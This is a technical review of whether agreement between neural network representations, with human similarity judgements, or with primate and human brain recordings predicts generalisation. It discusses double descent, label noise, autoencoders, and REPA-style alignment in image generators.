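Two groups can also have the same error but clearly different agreement. At SNR 5, $e$ is 0.69 at both $a=0.55$ and $a=1.29$, but $\rho$ is 0.38 in one case and 0.59 in the other. Both groups learn the same task with the same noise, so a change of units can't remove the difference.

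Most of the 0.69 error at $a=0.55$ is variance for Umar and Laio's students. They have different training inputs, so the errors that those inputs cause count as variance. Rocks and Mehta's formulas cover this case and give a squared bias of $(1-a)^2=0.20$ and a variance of 0.49. If every run had the same training inputs, as in Hastie and colleagues' formulas, 0.45 of the error would be bias.

Agreement is low at $a=0.55$ mainly because the students share so little of the teacher's rule. Their training sets cover 55% of the directions, so the average student's weights are 0.55 times the teacher's. The output that all students share then has a variance of $0.55^2=0.30$, relative to the signal. Adding the 0.49 that differs from student to student gives

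$$\rho=\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.49}=0.38.$$

At $a=1.29$, the average student has learned the full rule. The shared variance is 1, the part that differs is 0.69, and $\rho=1/1.69=0.59$.

We can also measure agreement by the expected squared difference between two students' outputs, which is twice the variance. The table gives both measures at SNR 5, with all variances and errors relative to the signal. These figures are calculated from the formulas of Rocks and Mehta and of Umar and Laio.

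| Examples per dimension, $a$ | Relative error, $e$ | Squared bias | Variance | Correlation, $\rho$ | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.39 |
| 1.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.29 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 1.38 |
| 2.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

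Ranking the students by correlation can be badly wrong. Those at $a=1.20$ are more correlated than those at $a=0.55$, yet they do no better than always predicting zero. Ranking by squared difference puts these two groups in the right order, but the squared difference is misleadingly small at $a=0.10$, where the students differ little because they have all learned almost nothing.

### The factor of $a$ in the theorem

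The formula for $a<1$ does not quite follow from the theorem's stated assumptions. The theorem assumes that the two training sets share the same main directions of variation. If both sets cover the same $n$ of these $d$ directions, as the sum in the paper's proof implies, the result is

$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{1-a}},$$

without the factor of $a$ in the numerator. At SNR 5 and $a=0.55$, this gives 0.69 instead of 0.38. With hardly any data it gives 0.83, while the published formula gives nearly zero.

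The missing factor appears if each training set covers its own random selection of directions. Each set then covers a fraction $a$ of the directions, and the two sets have a fraction $a^2$ in common. Separately drawn training sets overlap by this amount on average, so the published formula is correct for the experiment. For $a>1$, both sets cover every direction and the two versions of the formula agree.

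### Students with ReLU neurons

Umar and Laio next gave the students ReLU neurons and kept the teacher linear. The students had 200 inputs and 20 hidden neurons, so their first layer had 4,000 weights. Error peaked at around one training example per weight, and agreement dropped to a sharp minimum near the same point. But error stayed finite and agreement stayed above zero. The minimum was higher at higher SNR, so the students' representations still had something in common even there.

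Above the threshold, error was again nearly the same at every SNR, while agreement rose with the SNR. The earlier objection about units applies here too, because the same absolute error is smaller relative to a stronger signal. Below the threshold, students with a lower SNR had lower absolute error, probably also because their targets varied less.

The researchers then trained a linear network and a ReLU network on the same data at SNR 5. As expected with a linear teacher, the linear network had lower error at every amount of data except around its interpolation threshold, at 200 examples. But the ReLU network's hidden layer predicted neighbours in the linear network's hidden layer better than the reverse. Umar and Laio conclude that the network with the higher error had learned the more informative representation, and that task performance is a poor guide to the quality of a representation.

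Being "more informative" makes the ReLU layer better only in a weak sense. If training gives the linear network the simple form assumed in the theorem, its hidden layer carries one number per input, while the ReLU layer can vary in up to 20 directions. Inputs that are close in all of those directions will tend to get similar outputs, but inputs can also get similar outputs while differing in many of them. The ReLU layer may score higher because it keeps information that this task doesn't need. That information could help with another task, but Umar and Laio didn't test one.

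### Wrong labels in image classifiers

For classifiers, Umar and Laio used label noise in place of a low signal-to-noise ratio. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones and kept the test labels correct. They trained pairs of identical convolutional networks from the same initial weights on separate sets of CIFAR-10 photographs, using between 100 and 25,000 images per network.

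Test error peaked near the interpolation threshold, and more label noise made the peak higher. The last hidden layers agreed least near the threshold, and networks trained with more label noise agreed less on both sides of it. Fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits gave similar results. These experiments mostly support a link between agreement and error, since error rises and agreement falls with more label noise and near the threshold. Umar and Laio cite only the experiments with artificial data for their claim that equally accurate groups can differ in agreement.

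Label noise probably has this effect because it increases variance. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) found that test error usually fell steadily as networks grew, but enough label noise raised the variance and produced a peak. Noise also moves the threshold. *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that randomising 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10 labels made the training set harder to fit and moved the error peak to larger networks. Two networks of the same size can therefore be at different distances from their thresholds if they were trained with different amounts of label noise.

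The peak may matter less for the large pretrained models discussed earlier. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision Transformers improve with scale. It suggests that common training practices, such as stopping before the model fully fits the training data, may explain why.

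### Wide networks that agree despite wrong labels

Agreement and error separate more clearly when networks become very wide. For *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained ten copies of a network at each of many widths. The copies had different starting weights but the same training images and wrong labels. The researchers used 4,000 MNIST images and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

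They compared the copies using information imbalance, a simpler relative of conditional copula entropy. To calculate it, they find each input's nearest neighbour in one representation, take that neighbour's rank in the other, and average the ranks across inputs. The scaled result runs from about 0, when the first representation perfectly predicts neighbours in the second, to about 1, when it doesn't predict them at all.

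At first, the imbalance between hidden layers followed the test error closely. With noisy labels, it reached its first minimum at about the same network width as the error, rose as the networks began to overfit, and then fell again. With clean MNIST labels, neither curve had much of a peak. In these networks, the imbalance could show where overfitting begins without test labels.

In the widest networks, hidden-layer agreement was no longer linked to test error. The imbalance between hidden layers fell towards zero at every noise level, but networks trained on noisy labels still had higher test error. Their hidden layers also came to match those of networks trained on clean labels.

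Copies trained on clean labels had nearly equivalent logits once they were wide enough, but copies trained on noisy labels did not, even though they shared the same wrong labels. More noise led to more disagreement. The damage from label noise therefore showed up in the agreement between outputs but not in the agreement between hidden layers. The adversarially trained networks described earlier showed a similar pattern.

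Umar and colleagues suggest that very wide hidden layers come to resemble random features, the activations of a layer whose weights stay at random values. If so, much of the agreement between very wide networks comes from width rather than learning. In their MNIST experiments, a layer trained on clean labels and a layer of random features predicted each other's neighbours increasingly well as the networks and training sets grew together. The exception was training on entirely random labels, which left the hidden layer less informative than random features.

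Another possible reason is that networks learn from the correct labels first. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* analyses a two-layer convolutional network and finds an early stage in which the network fits all the correctly labelled examples and ignores the mislabelled ones. Networks trained with different amounts of label noise could therefore learn the same useful features before memorising wrong labels. Both explanations may apply, although they differ in what the shared representation contains.

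Hidden layers can be more sensitive to label noise than this. CKA separated the ResNet-18 networks in the *ReSi* benchmark by their share of random labels. But the noisy networks in that benchmark had at least 50% random labels and a different architecture, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

Umar and colleagues also compared each network's hidden layer with its own logits. In wide networks, the better the hidden layer predicted neighbours among the logits, the lower the loss. They suggest that a low imbalance is sufficient for good generalisation, but this can't be true in general, because reversing the sign of every logit would leave the imbalance unchanged while making the network predict the class it had ranked last.

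### Lower test loss, worse representation

Test error can itself be a poor measure of what a network has learned. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, give an exact example with autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their inputs. The inputs follow the formula

$$x=\lambda\frac{u}{\sqrt d}+S\left(\nu\frac{v}{\sqrt d}+z\right),$$

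where $z$ is random noise, $u$ and $v$ are fixed directions, and $\lambda$ and $\nu$ are two hidden factors that vary from input to input. The matrix $S$ shrinks the data along $v$ so that its variance there is no larger than in an ordinary direction.

In the main simulations, $\nu$ is positive when $\lambda$ is far from zero in either direction and negative when $\lambda$ is close to zero, so the two factors are dependent but uncorrelated. A method that uses only variances and correlations can find $u$ but not $v$.

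The autoencoders have a single hidden unit with weights $w$ and produce the reconstruction

$$\hat x=\frac{w}{\sqrt d}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is either linear or a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A linear autoencoder performs principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, so it learns only $u$. Conde Mendes and colleagues show that several nonlinear ones, including ReLU, learn something about both directions if they have enough data. Not every nonlinearity works, and in these simulations an autoencoder with a tanh function also missed $v$.

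The linear autoencoder still always has the lowest reconstruction error on both training and test data. Every reconstruction lies on the line along $w$. The closest point to $x$ on that line is the projection of $x$, which a linear autoencoder computes, so a nonlinear function cannot do better.

The researchers then used the learned weights to classify new inputs by which side of zero they fall on along $v$. The linear autoencoder did no better than chance, while the nonlinear ones that had learned about $v$ made far fewer errors. Even among these, test loss predicted accuracy poorly. ReLU had a higher test loss than a similar function called ELU but classified better when there was enough data.

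Conde Mendes and colleagues' result implies that any two linear autoencoders trained on unlimited data agree perfectly, apart from a possible change of sign, because both learn the same direction $u$. The study did not measure agreement between autoencoders. These linear autoencoders also have the lowest possible test loss for this design, but none of them encodes which side of zero an input falls on along $v$.

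## Does agreement with people or brains predict generalisation?

Networks can agree because they have the same width, training images or wrong labels. None of these affects how similar two pictures look to a person or how a monkey's brain responds to them. People and brains provide the same reference for every network, and they did not learn from the network's training set. They aren't completely independent of the networks, since people wrote the labels and captions that many vision models learn from.

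Comparing a network with a fixed reference can also expose errors that comparing copies of one network misses, because the reference may not share the copies' bias. But where the reference is wrong, a network can score well by making the same mistakes. This argument is about answers and applies to hidden layers only by analogy, but it suggests that agreement with people should help mainly on tasks that people do well.

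### Measuring agreement with people and brains

People can rate the similarity of two pictures from 0 to 10, or arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together. Researchers average the results across participants to get a human similarity matrix, then correlate it with the network's. In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the others. The network's choice is the picture left over once the two with the most similar representations are paired. Guessing gives 33% agreement. On the THINGS collection of object photographs, people agree with one another only about 67% of the time, which is the practical ceiling for a network.

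Comparisons with brains mostly use linear predictivity. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) used recordings from 88 electrodes in monkeys' V4 and 168 in their inferotemporal cortex (IT), two later stages of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. For each network, they fitted a linear regression from one layer to the recordings on 90% of 2,560 images and predicted the responses to the remaining 10%. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest value possible. The regression can reweight the network's neurons, whereas similarity judgements can test a representation as it stands.

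### A U-shape in 491 vision models

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked whether models that arrange pictures as people do learn better from a few examples. Their argument starts with a teacher who wants to tell a student where a new object belongs. The teacher can only answer questions such as "is it closer to this object than to that one?" If the two have different representations, a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers will be wrong from the student's point of view. This is like sending bits down a noisy line, and each answer carries

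$$C(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. The number of answers needed grows as $1/C$. It is about 1.9 times the minimum when 10% of answers are wrong and 8.4 times when 30% are. At 50% the student learns nothing. Beyond that point learning gets easier again, because a student who knows that most answers are wrong can reverse them all. The theory therefore predicts that few-shot learning is best at high or very low alignment and worst in between.

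The experiment compared 491 models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. To test few-shot learning, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's representation, using 1 to 80 examples per class from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The five models most aligned with people did far better than the five closest to average alignment, and the five least aligned also tended to do better than those with average alignment. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variance in accuracy when the classifiers were trained on one example per class.

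Accuracy on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet followed the same pattern. The table shows the average accuracy of each group of five, with alignment measured by the ordinary correlation between similarity matrices:

| Test images | Most aligned | Average | Least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that most models misclassify (ImageNet-A) | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 62% | 39% | 51% |
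| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

These gaps make the link look stronger than it is, because a group of five may contain several closely related models. Across all 491 models, after adjusting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, a model's accuracy on these tests correlated with its squared distance from average alignment at only 0.17 to 0.24. On ImageNet-A, a straight line fitted the data better than a U-shaped curve.

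Linear correlations can be misleading when the relationship is U-shaped. Suppose five models have alignments of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and accuracies of 70%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation across all five is zero, although alignment determines accuracy exactly. It is −1 for the first three models and +1 for the last three. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that this is why earlier studies disagreed about whether alignment with people helps.

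The theory explains the right-hand side of the U better than the left. It puts the low point where a model and people agree on half of the comparisons, but the experiment measured distance from the average model, whose agreement with people need not be near 50%. To benefit from reversing answers, a model would have to contradict people on most comparisons, which seems unlikely for a trained vision model. The left side may instead mostly reflect particular families of models. For example, every BEiT model (a type that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures) had very low alignment and high few-shot accuracy. Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet raised both alignment and few-shot accuracy, so some of the right-hand side may also come from training data.

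The link was weaker for pictures of clothing than for CIFAR-100, and weaker still for handwritten digits. That makes sense, because the human judgements were about photographs of natural objects and scenes, and provide little information about how to arrange digits.

### More accurate vision models and the visual cortex

In the early years of deep learning, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT responses better. An early comparison found a correlation of 0.92, though the correlation was weaker among the best networks. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that networks predicted IT responses less well as ImageNet accuracy rose. A ResNet with 84.9% accuracy predicted the neurons' responses no better than a ConvNeXt with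 74.3%. Neither self-supervised nor adversarial training removed the trade-off.

The recordings also showed that the neurons responded strongly to the parts of an image containing faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces. The best-fitting units of a highly accurate network, however, responded strongly to the background. Linsley and colleagues then trained six networks to rely on the parts of each image that people had marked as important for recognising the object. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others, which suggests that the poor fit is due more to the usual training than to the architecture.

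The evidence for a decline has weaknesses. Each monkey saw only 14 images, and the electrodes were in areas chosen because they respond to faces. The argument also relies partly on a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and neural fit. This front always slopes downwards, even if accuracy and neural fit are unrelated, so the slope isn't evidence of a trade-off.

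Linsley, Feng and Serre's later review, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), placed the turning point at about 70% ImageNet accuracy. On the public Brain-Score benchmark, neural fit rose with accuracy up to that point, where the networks explained about half of the variance in IT, and then fell. The review reported a similar reversal among hundreds of networks from a standard library. EVA-02, a 2023 model that labels ImageNet images more accurately than people, predicted IT responses no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

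Gokce and Schrimpf had more control over the comparison because they trained over 600 networks themselves, varying size, architecture and data. They fitted separate curves for agreement with neurons and agreement with behaviour:

$$S_{\mathrm{neural}}=0.48-0.55\,C^{-0.16},\qquad S_{\mathrm{behaviour}}=1-1.4\,C^{-0.06}.$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. The behavioural score measures how closely a network's confusions between objects match those of primates. Neural agreement levels off at 0.48, while behavioural agreement keeps rising towards a perfect score. By this formula, halving the remaining gap in behavioural agreement takes about 100,000 times as much computation, so predicting perfect agreement requires extrapolating a long way.

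The two kinds of agreement can therefore diverge as networks improve. Neural agreement also depends on more than training, since ResNets and other convolutional networks scored fairly well on it before training.

The most recent evidence favours a plateau over a decline. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) combined eight datasets of monkey and human recordings. More accurate networks agreed more with the brain on average, with smaller and smaller gains among the most accurate. This makes a general decline unlikely, but it doesn't quite refute the earlier result, because an average over many brain areas and types of recording could hide a decline in IT.

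Gokce and colleagues also raised agreement directly by training networks on brain recordings and ImageNet labels together. In a small vision Transformer, average neural agreement rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Agreement also rose and accuracy fell in four other networks. The gain in agreement usually carried over to recordings from other datasets, so it wasn't just overfitting to one experiment. These results show that more agreement with the brain need not bring lower test error. The loss of accuracy doesn't mean that brain-like features are harmful, because any additional training goal can compete with the original one.

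### Language models and brain scans

Evidence from language is similarly mixed. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scan studies and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better. In one of the studies, the match improved with the logarithm of model size.

But larger models also have wider layers, which give a regression more features for predicting brain activity. Another study in the review compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width and architecture. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed, which suggests that some of the apparent link between model quality and brain match comes from width. A third study found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions.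 Further improvement in predicting text brought no closer match, which resembles the plateau in vision.

### Robustness and responses to unusual images

Ordinary accuracy might be the wrong measure to compare with brain agreement, since people are especially good at recognising objects in unfamiliar conditions. In *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli*, Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore used effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on unfamiliar images than expected from its ordinary accuracy. They compared 70 ImageNet-trained models with human brain scans recorded while people looked at natural or synthetic images.

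Models that were more robust to changes in texture agreed more with the early visual areas V1 and V2, whether people had viewed natural or synthetic images. In the later areas V4 and IT, this was true only when people had viewed synthetic images.

Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for ordinary accuracy, with a clear link in a later visual area and none in V1. The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Together, they show that "agreement with the brain" is too broad a predictor, because whether there is a link can depend on which brain area and images are chosen.

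### Training models towards human judgements

The correlations so far can't show whether human-like representations cause better generalisation. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making vision models more human-like and then measuring their performance.

They began with SigLIP, a large model trained on images and text, and fitted a linear transformation of its representation to millions of human odd-one-out choices. This raised its agreement with people from 44% to 62%. The transformed model became the teacher. The researchers grouped ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representation and drew ten million sets of three, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. They then trained other models, the students, to minimise

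$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{s=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\Vert\,q_s)+\lambda\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2.$$

For each set $s$ of three photographs in a batch of $B$ sets, $p_s$ and $q_s$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each pair being the most similar, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The last term keeps the student's weights $\theta$ close to their original values $\theta_0$, to preserve what the student has already learned.

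The students improved on most of the tests:

- With one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The ten datasets included birds, flowers, pets and scenes. DINOv2's accuracy on pets rose 2.7-fold. In the other eight combinations there was no improvement.
- On four tests in which the training and test images came from different subgroups of each class, every model improved. A classifier trained only on ImageNet labels gained most.
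- On ImageNet-A, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

Agreement with people did not improve on every test. DINOv1 was already good at judging small differences within a category, and its score on that task didn't change. Agreement with people's similarity ratings also didn't clearly improve for fruits, furniture or vegetables.

The subgroup tests favour this method because they require a model to recognise a broad category from members it hasn't seen, and the training specifically brings members of broad categories closer together. But the models also improved on ImageNet-A, which wasn't designed around categories.

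A more serious question is how much of the benefit comes from people and how much from SigLIP, which saw far more data than some of the students. A preprint of the paper, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), reports a control in which students copied SigLIP without the human adjustment. The table shows how often each student agreed with people about the odd one out among three pictures from very different categories:

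| Student | Before | After copying unadjusted SigLIP | After copying human-adjusted SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-B) | 36% | 56% | 68% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43% | 54% | 66% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 69% |
| Smaller SigLIP | 47% | 52% | 68% |

For the ImageNet classifier, well over half of the gain in agreement with people came from copying a stronger model. For DINOv2, copying the unadjusted teacher made agreement worse, so the human judgements were essential. The gains in accuracy and robustness listed above are relative to each student's own performance before training, so they could come from either the human judgements or copying the teacher.

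Still, this is some of the best evidence that changing a representation can improve generalisation. In this experiment, the students became more like one another as they agreed more with people and performed better in new conditions.

### Different representations with the same neural fit

Linear predictivity may give equal scores to networks that have little in common. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out where the errors in a regression come from. They split a network's representation into its main directions of variation and wrote the share of the neural response that the regression fails to predict as

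$$E=\sum_i W_iE_i.$$

$W_i$ is the share of the neural response that lies along direction $i$, and $E_i$ measures how poorly the regression learns that direction from the available data. The regression learns directions with large variance first. A network can therefore predict neurons well because its directions match the neural response, or because the distribution of its variance makes regression easy.

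The same total error can also be concentrated or spread out. Canatar and colleagues describe this with a radius $R$ and a dimension $D$:

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i(W_iE_i)^2},\qquad D=\frac{\big(\sum_iW_iE_i\big)^2}{\sum_i(W_iE_i)^2},\qquad E=R\sqrt D.$$

If an error of 0.5 lies entirely along one direction, $R$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 1. If it is spread evenly over 100 directions, $R$ is 0.05 and $D$ is 100. A neural benchmark gives networks with these two errors the same score, although the first misses one large feature of the neural response and the second makes small errors on many features.

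In practice too, among 516 layers from 32 vision networks, those with similar errors had a wide range of values for $R$ and $D$. In V1, trained networks predicted the recordings only slightly better than untrained ones. Adversarial training brought networks' main directions closer to activity in early visual areas, although it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Neither result suggests that agreement with early visual areas is a good guide to test error.

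### Recovering a known model

A flexible comparison that works should at least identify the right model when we already know which one it is. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using 20 vision models and the THINGS odd-one-out task. They fitted a linear transformation of each model's representation to 4.5 million human choices, then used one of the transformed models to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show. Finally, they fitted all 20 original models to the artificial choices and checked whether the model that had generated them ranked first.

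The right model often didn't come first. With a few thousand choices, it came first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000 choices, more than most experiments collect, it came first less than half the time, and with 4.2 million, still less than 80%. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. When the researchers added ten more models and tried to identify only the type of training (with labels, without labels, or with images and text), they were right just 73.7% of the time.

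The mistakes were systematic. A version of CLIP was often selected as the best match when another model had generated the data, and the models whose representations had to change most to fit human choices were the hardest to identify as the source. Such mistakes could create or hide a correlation between human alignment and generalisation, depending on how well the favoured models generalise, whereas random mistakes would only weaken one.

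Restricting the linear transformation made it easier to identify the right model, but the models then predicted human choices less well. Avitan and Golan suggest choosing pictures that the models disagree on, since randomly chosen pictures often fail to distinguish the models. They simulated only behaviour, so the failure rate for brain recordings could be higher or lower. The objection applies less to the U-shape among the 491 models, because Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared each representation with human judgements without fitting a transformation first.

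## Does training a network to agree with another make it better?

Size, data and training method can all raise both agreement and accuracy, so a correlation between the two can't show whether agreement itself helps. An experiment can test this by keeping a network's size and training data fixed, adding a term to its training loss that rewards agreement with another network, and measuring whether test error falls.

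Even then, the improvement may come from information the other network learned in training. A student that imitates a teacher trained on more photographs learns something about those photographs. The same doubt applied to the vision models that researchers trained to better match human judgements, because their teacher was also a stronger model.

The cleanest test would train a network to agree with a sibling, a copy of the same network trained on the same data from another seed. Morcos and colleagues found a correlation between agreement and test accuracy, which raises the question of whether training siblings to agree would improve them, but there seems to be no published test of this. Mutual learning comes close, since it trains networks side by side to match each other's predictions, but it rewards functional agreement rather than similar hidden layers.

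Training a network to agree with a sibling probably improves it little. Suppose each network's error is $B^2+V$, its squared bias plus its variance. If one network copies its sibling's outputs exactly, it takes on the sibling's error, which is also $B^2+V$ on average. If both networks instead learn to output the average of their predictions, the error falls to $B^2+V/2$, but their shared bias remains. Rewarding similar hidden layers may help even less, since a network can often rearrange its hidden layer without changing its outputs.

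### Image generators with a teacher

Most of the evidence comes from image generators and uses a teacher that knows more than the student. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, introduced the best-known method, REPA. They applied it to diffusion transformers, which are diffusion models built on the Transformer architecture. In training, the generator receives a mixture of a compressed image $x$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

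$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+t\,\epsilon,$$

and learns to predict $\epsilon-x$, the direction from image to noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps.

REPA adds a second goal. The teacher, usually DINOv2, sees the clean image and represents each of its $N$ patches by a vector $y_n$. The generator sees only the noisy version. A small extra network $g$ converts the generator's hidden vector $h_n$ for the same patch into the teacher's format, and the new loss is

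$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{denoise}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(y_n,\,g(h_n)\big)\right].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and generating pictures afterwards requires neither the teacher nor $g$.

The researchers measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the representation of an image classifier. Lower is better. With the same ImageNet photographs and 400,000 training steps, REPA improved generators of every size:

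| Generator | Parameters | FID without REPA | FID with REPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-B/2 | 130 million | 33.0 | 24.4 |
| SiT-L/2 | 458 million | 18.8 | 9.7 |
| SiT-XL/2 | 675 million | 17.2 | 7.9 |

Without REPA, the largest generator needed 7 million steps to reach an FID of 8.3, so REPA made training at least 17.5 times as fast. REPA also improved the result of long training, lowering the FID to 5.9 after 4 million steps.

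A generator that reproduced its training photographs could still score well on FID, so FID doesn't measure generalisation as test error does. FID also relies on a classifier's representation, so it might give better scores to a generator trained to resemble a recognition model. This bias is probably minor, because in a later comparison REPA also improved a quality score that doesn't use that classifier.

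More agreement did not always improve the images. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.0 barely changed the FID of the largest generator. Moving the term from layer 8 to layer 16 of the 24-layer SiT-L/2 let a simple classifier recognise objects more accurately from the aligned layer (71.1% against 68.1%), but worsened FID from 10.0 to 12.1. The researchers suggest that the later layers need to be left free to model fine detail.

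### What the student gets from the teacher

Yu, Kwak and colleagues concluded that teachers with better representations, as judged by how well a simple classifier does on them, also produce better generators. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested this with 27 teachers and found that a teacher's ImageNet accuracy correlated with the resulting FID at only 0.26, ignoring sign. Spatial structure, meaning how much more similar nearby patches of an image are than distant ones, correlated at about 0.85 or more on each of four measures. One of these measures is

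$$\mathrm{LDS}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{near}}\big[\cos(y_m,y_n)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{far}}\big[\cos(y_m,y_n)\big],$$

where the first average covers pairs of nearby patches and the second covers distant pairs.

Less accurate teachers sometimes gave better results. PE-Core-G, with 82.8% accuracy, produced an FID of 32.3. A small model derived from it and tuned for spatial detail had only 53.1% accuracy but produced a lower (better) FID of about 21. Even SIFT and HOG, hand-designed image descriptions from before deep learning, gave some improvement over no teacher.

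The researchers also changed one teacher directly, by adding a fraction of DINOv2's summary vector for the whole image to every patch vector. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, while FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. This shows that a change that improves a teacher's classification accuracy can make it a worse teacher. It doesn't show that knowledge of the whole image is harmful, because adding the same vector to every patch also makes the patches more alike.

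Singh and colleagues made training faster still with iREPA, which subtracts part of the average patch vector from the teacher's representation and replaces $g$ with a simple convolution. Both changes are designed to preserve spatial structure. In *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026), a version that also matches the similarities between patches reached an FID of 7.17 on SiT-XL/2 after 400,000 steps, compared with 7.52 for iREPA and 7.9 for REPA.

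This differs from the agreement in most of the earlier experiments. CKA and the nearest-neighbour score usually compare how two networks arrange whole images, whereas spatial structure is how the patches within one image are arranged. A teacher can capture spatial structure well and still be poor at distinguishing dogs from wolves.

In *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested where in the network alignment helps. They continued training one partly trained generator in fourteen separate runs, each aligning one of its layers with one target from the teacher. Alignment tended to improve FID more where the two networks were less similar without it. The rank correlation between FID improvement and CKA was −0.85, with CKA measured between the same layer and target using a generator trained without alignment.

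They explain this by what the generator fails to learn unaided. For each of several teacher layers, they isolated the part that a linear regression could not predict from the layer before. They then measured the share of this new part, $R^2$, that a regression could recover from the generator's hidden layer, and defined a gap

$$N=1-\frac{R^2}{R_*^2},$$

where $R_*^2$ is the best recovery they found anywhere. If the best recovery is 0.20, a layer with a recovery of 0.02 has a gap of 0.9. Even after 400,000 steps, the unaligned generator had learned almost nothing of what the deepest teacher layers add. The gap ranked the fourteen runs almost correctly, with a correlation of 0.92, and aligning the generator with the target it already knew best made its images slightly worse.

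This fits the view that the benefit comes mostly from missing knowledge. But the same paper also compared methods that use no pretrained vision model, which is the control that the question needs. All the generators in this table are SiT-B/2 after 400,000 steps:

| What the generator agrees with | FID |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.15 |
| DINOv2 (REPA) | 22.39 |
| DINOv2 (iREPA) | 20.40 |
| A deeper layer of a running average of itself | 28.84 |
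| Similarities within the compressed image | 31.36 |
| Features of the image compressor | 37.52 |

Training the generator to match its own deeper layers gave about half of REPA's improvement without any outside knowledge. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran each method with only one seed, but they estimate that differences above about 1.5 are reliable, and this one is 6.3. So a better-informed teacher isn't the only source of improvement. The comparison doesn't test whether agreement between sibling networks helps, because a deeper layer of the same network may be a useful target for reasons unrelated to agreement between networks.

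### When the term stops helping

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't*, found that switching REPA off after 400,000 steps gave better images than keeping it on, while switching it off after 100,000 gave worse ones. To see why, they compared the weight changes that the two parts of the loss call for, using the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\cos\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{denoise}},\ \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{REPA}}\big).$$

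A positive cosine means a small step towards agreement also improves denoising. For images with little noise left, where the generator works on texture and fine detail, the cosine was positive early in training. It fell to about zero between 200,000 and 400,000 steps and then turned negative.

They suggest that the teacher provides little information about fine detail, because a network trained for recognition learns to discard it. In support of this, giving the teacher blurred images barely changed REPA's early benefit.

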